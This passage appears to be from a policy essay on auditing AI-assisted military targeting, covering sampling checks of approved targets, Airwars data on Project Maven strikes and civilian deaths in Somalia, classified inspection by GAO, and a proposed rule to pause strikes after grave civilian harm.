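Inspectors could not rely on logs alone, because a file may stay open for half an hour while the analyst is at lunch. They would also need to re-examine a random sample of approved targets, using evidence that the first reviewers lacked. If they checked 300 and found no wrong ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved targets were wrong. At five hours each, the checks would take 1,500 hours, or 125 shifts of 12 hours, which is a small amount of work for a campaign of 13,000 targets.

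Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. Airwars's minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish the technology's role from a large enough sample. If a log marked which of the 153 strikes began with a Maven detection, an inspector could compare them with the others under the same rules of engagement. That comparison could still mislead, since commanders may have used Maven in the harder cases.

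Most of these records would have to stay secret because they reveal intelligence sources. Inspectors from GAO or a congressional committee who hold security clearances could read them and publish only the rates. An enemy would gain little from knowing that reviewers caught 60% of planted errors, though the figure might embarrass a government.

Publication would also need to lead to action. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit and explain publicly what happened after AI-supported strikes cause grave civilian harm. Halting a whole campaign in the middle of a war would be a serious military disadvantage, and an enemy might try to provoke a halt by putting civilians near targets. A narrower rule could suspend only the strikes that rest on the same kind of evidence. After Minab, that rule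 would have suspended strikes on every fixed target in Iran whose entry was years old until someone had looked at a new image.
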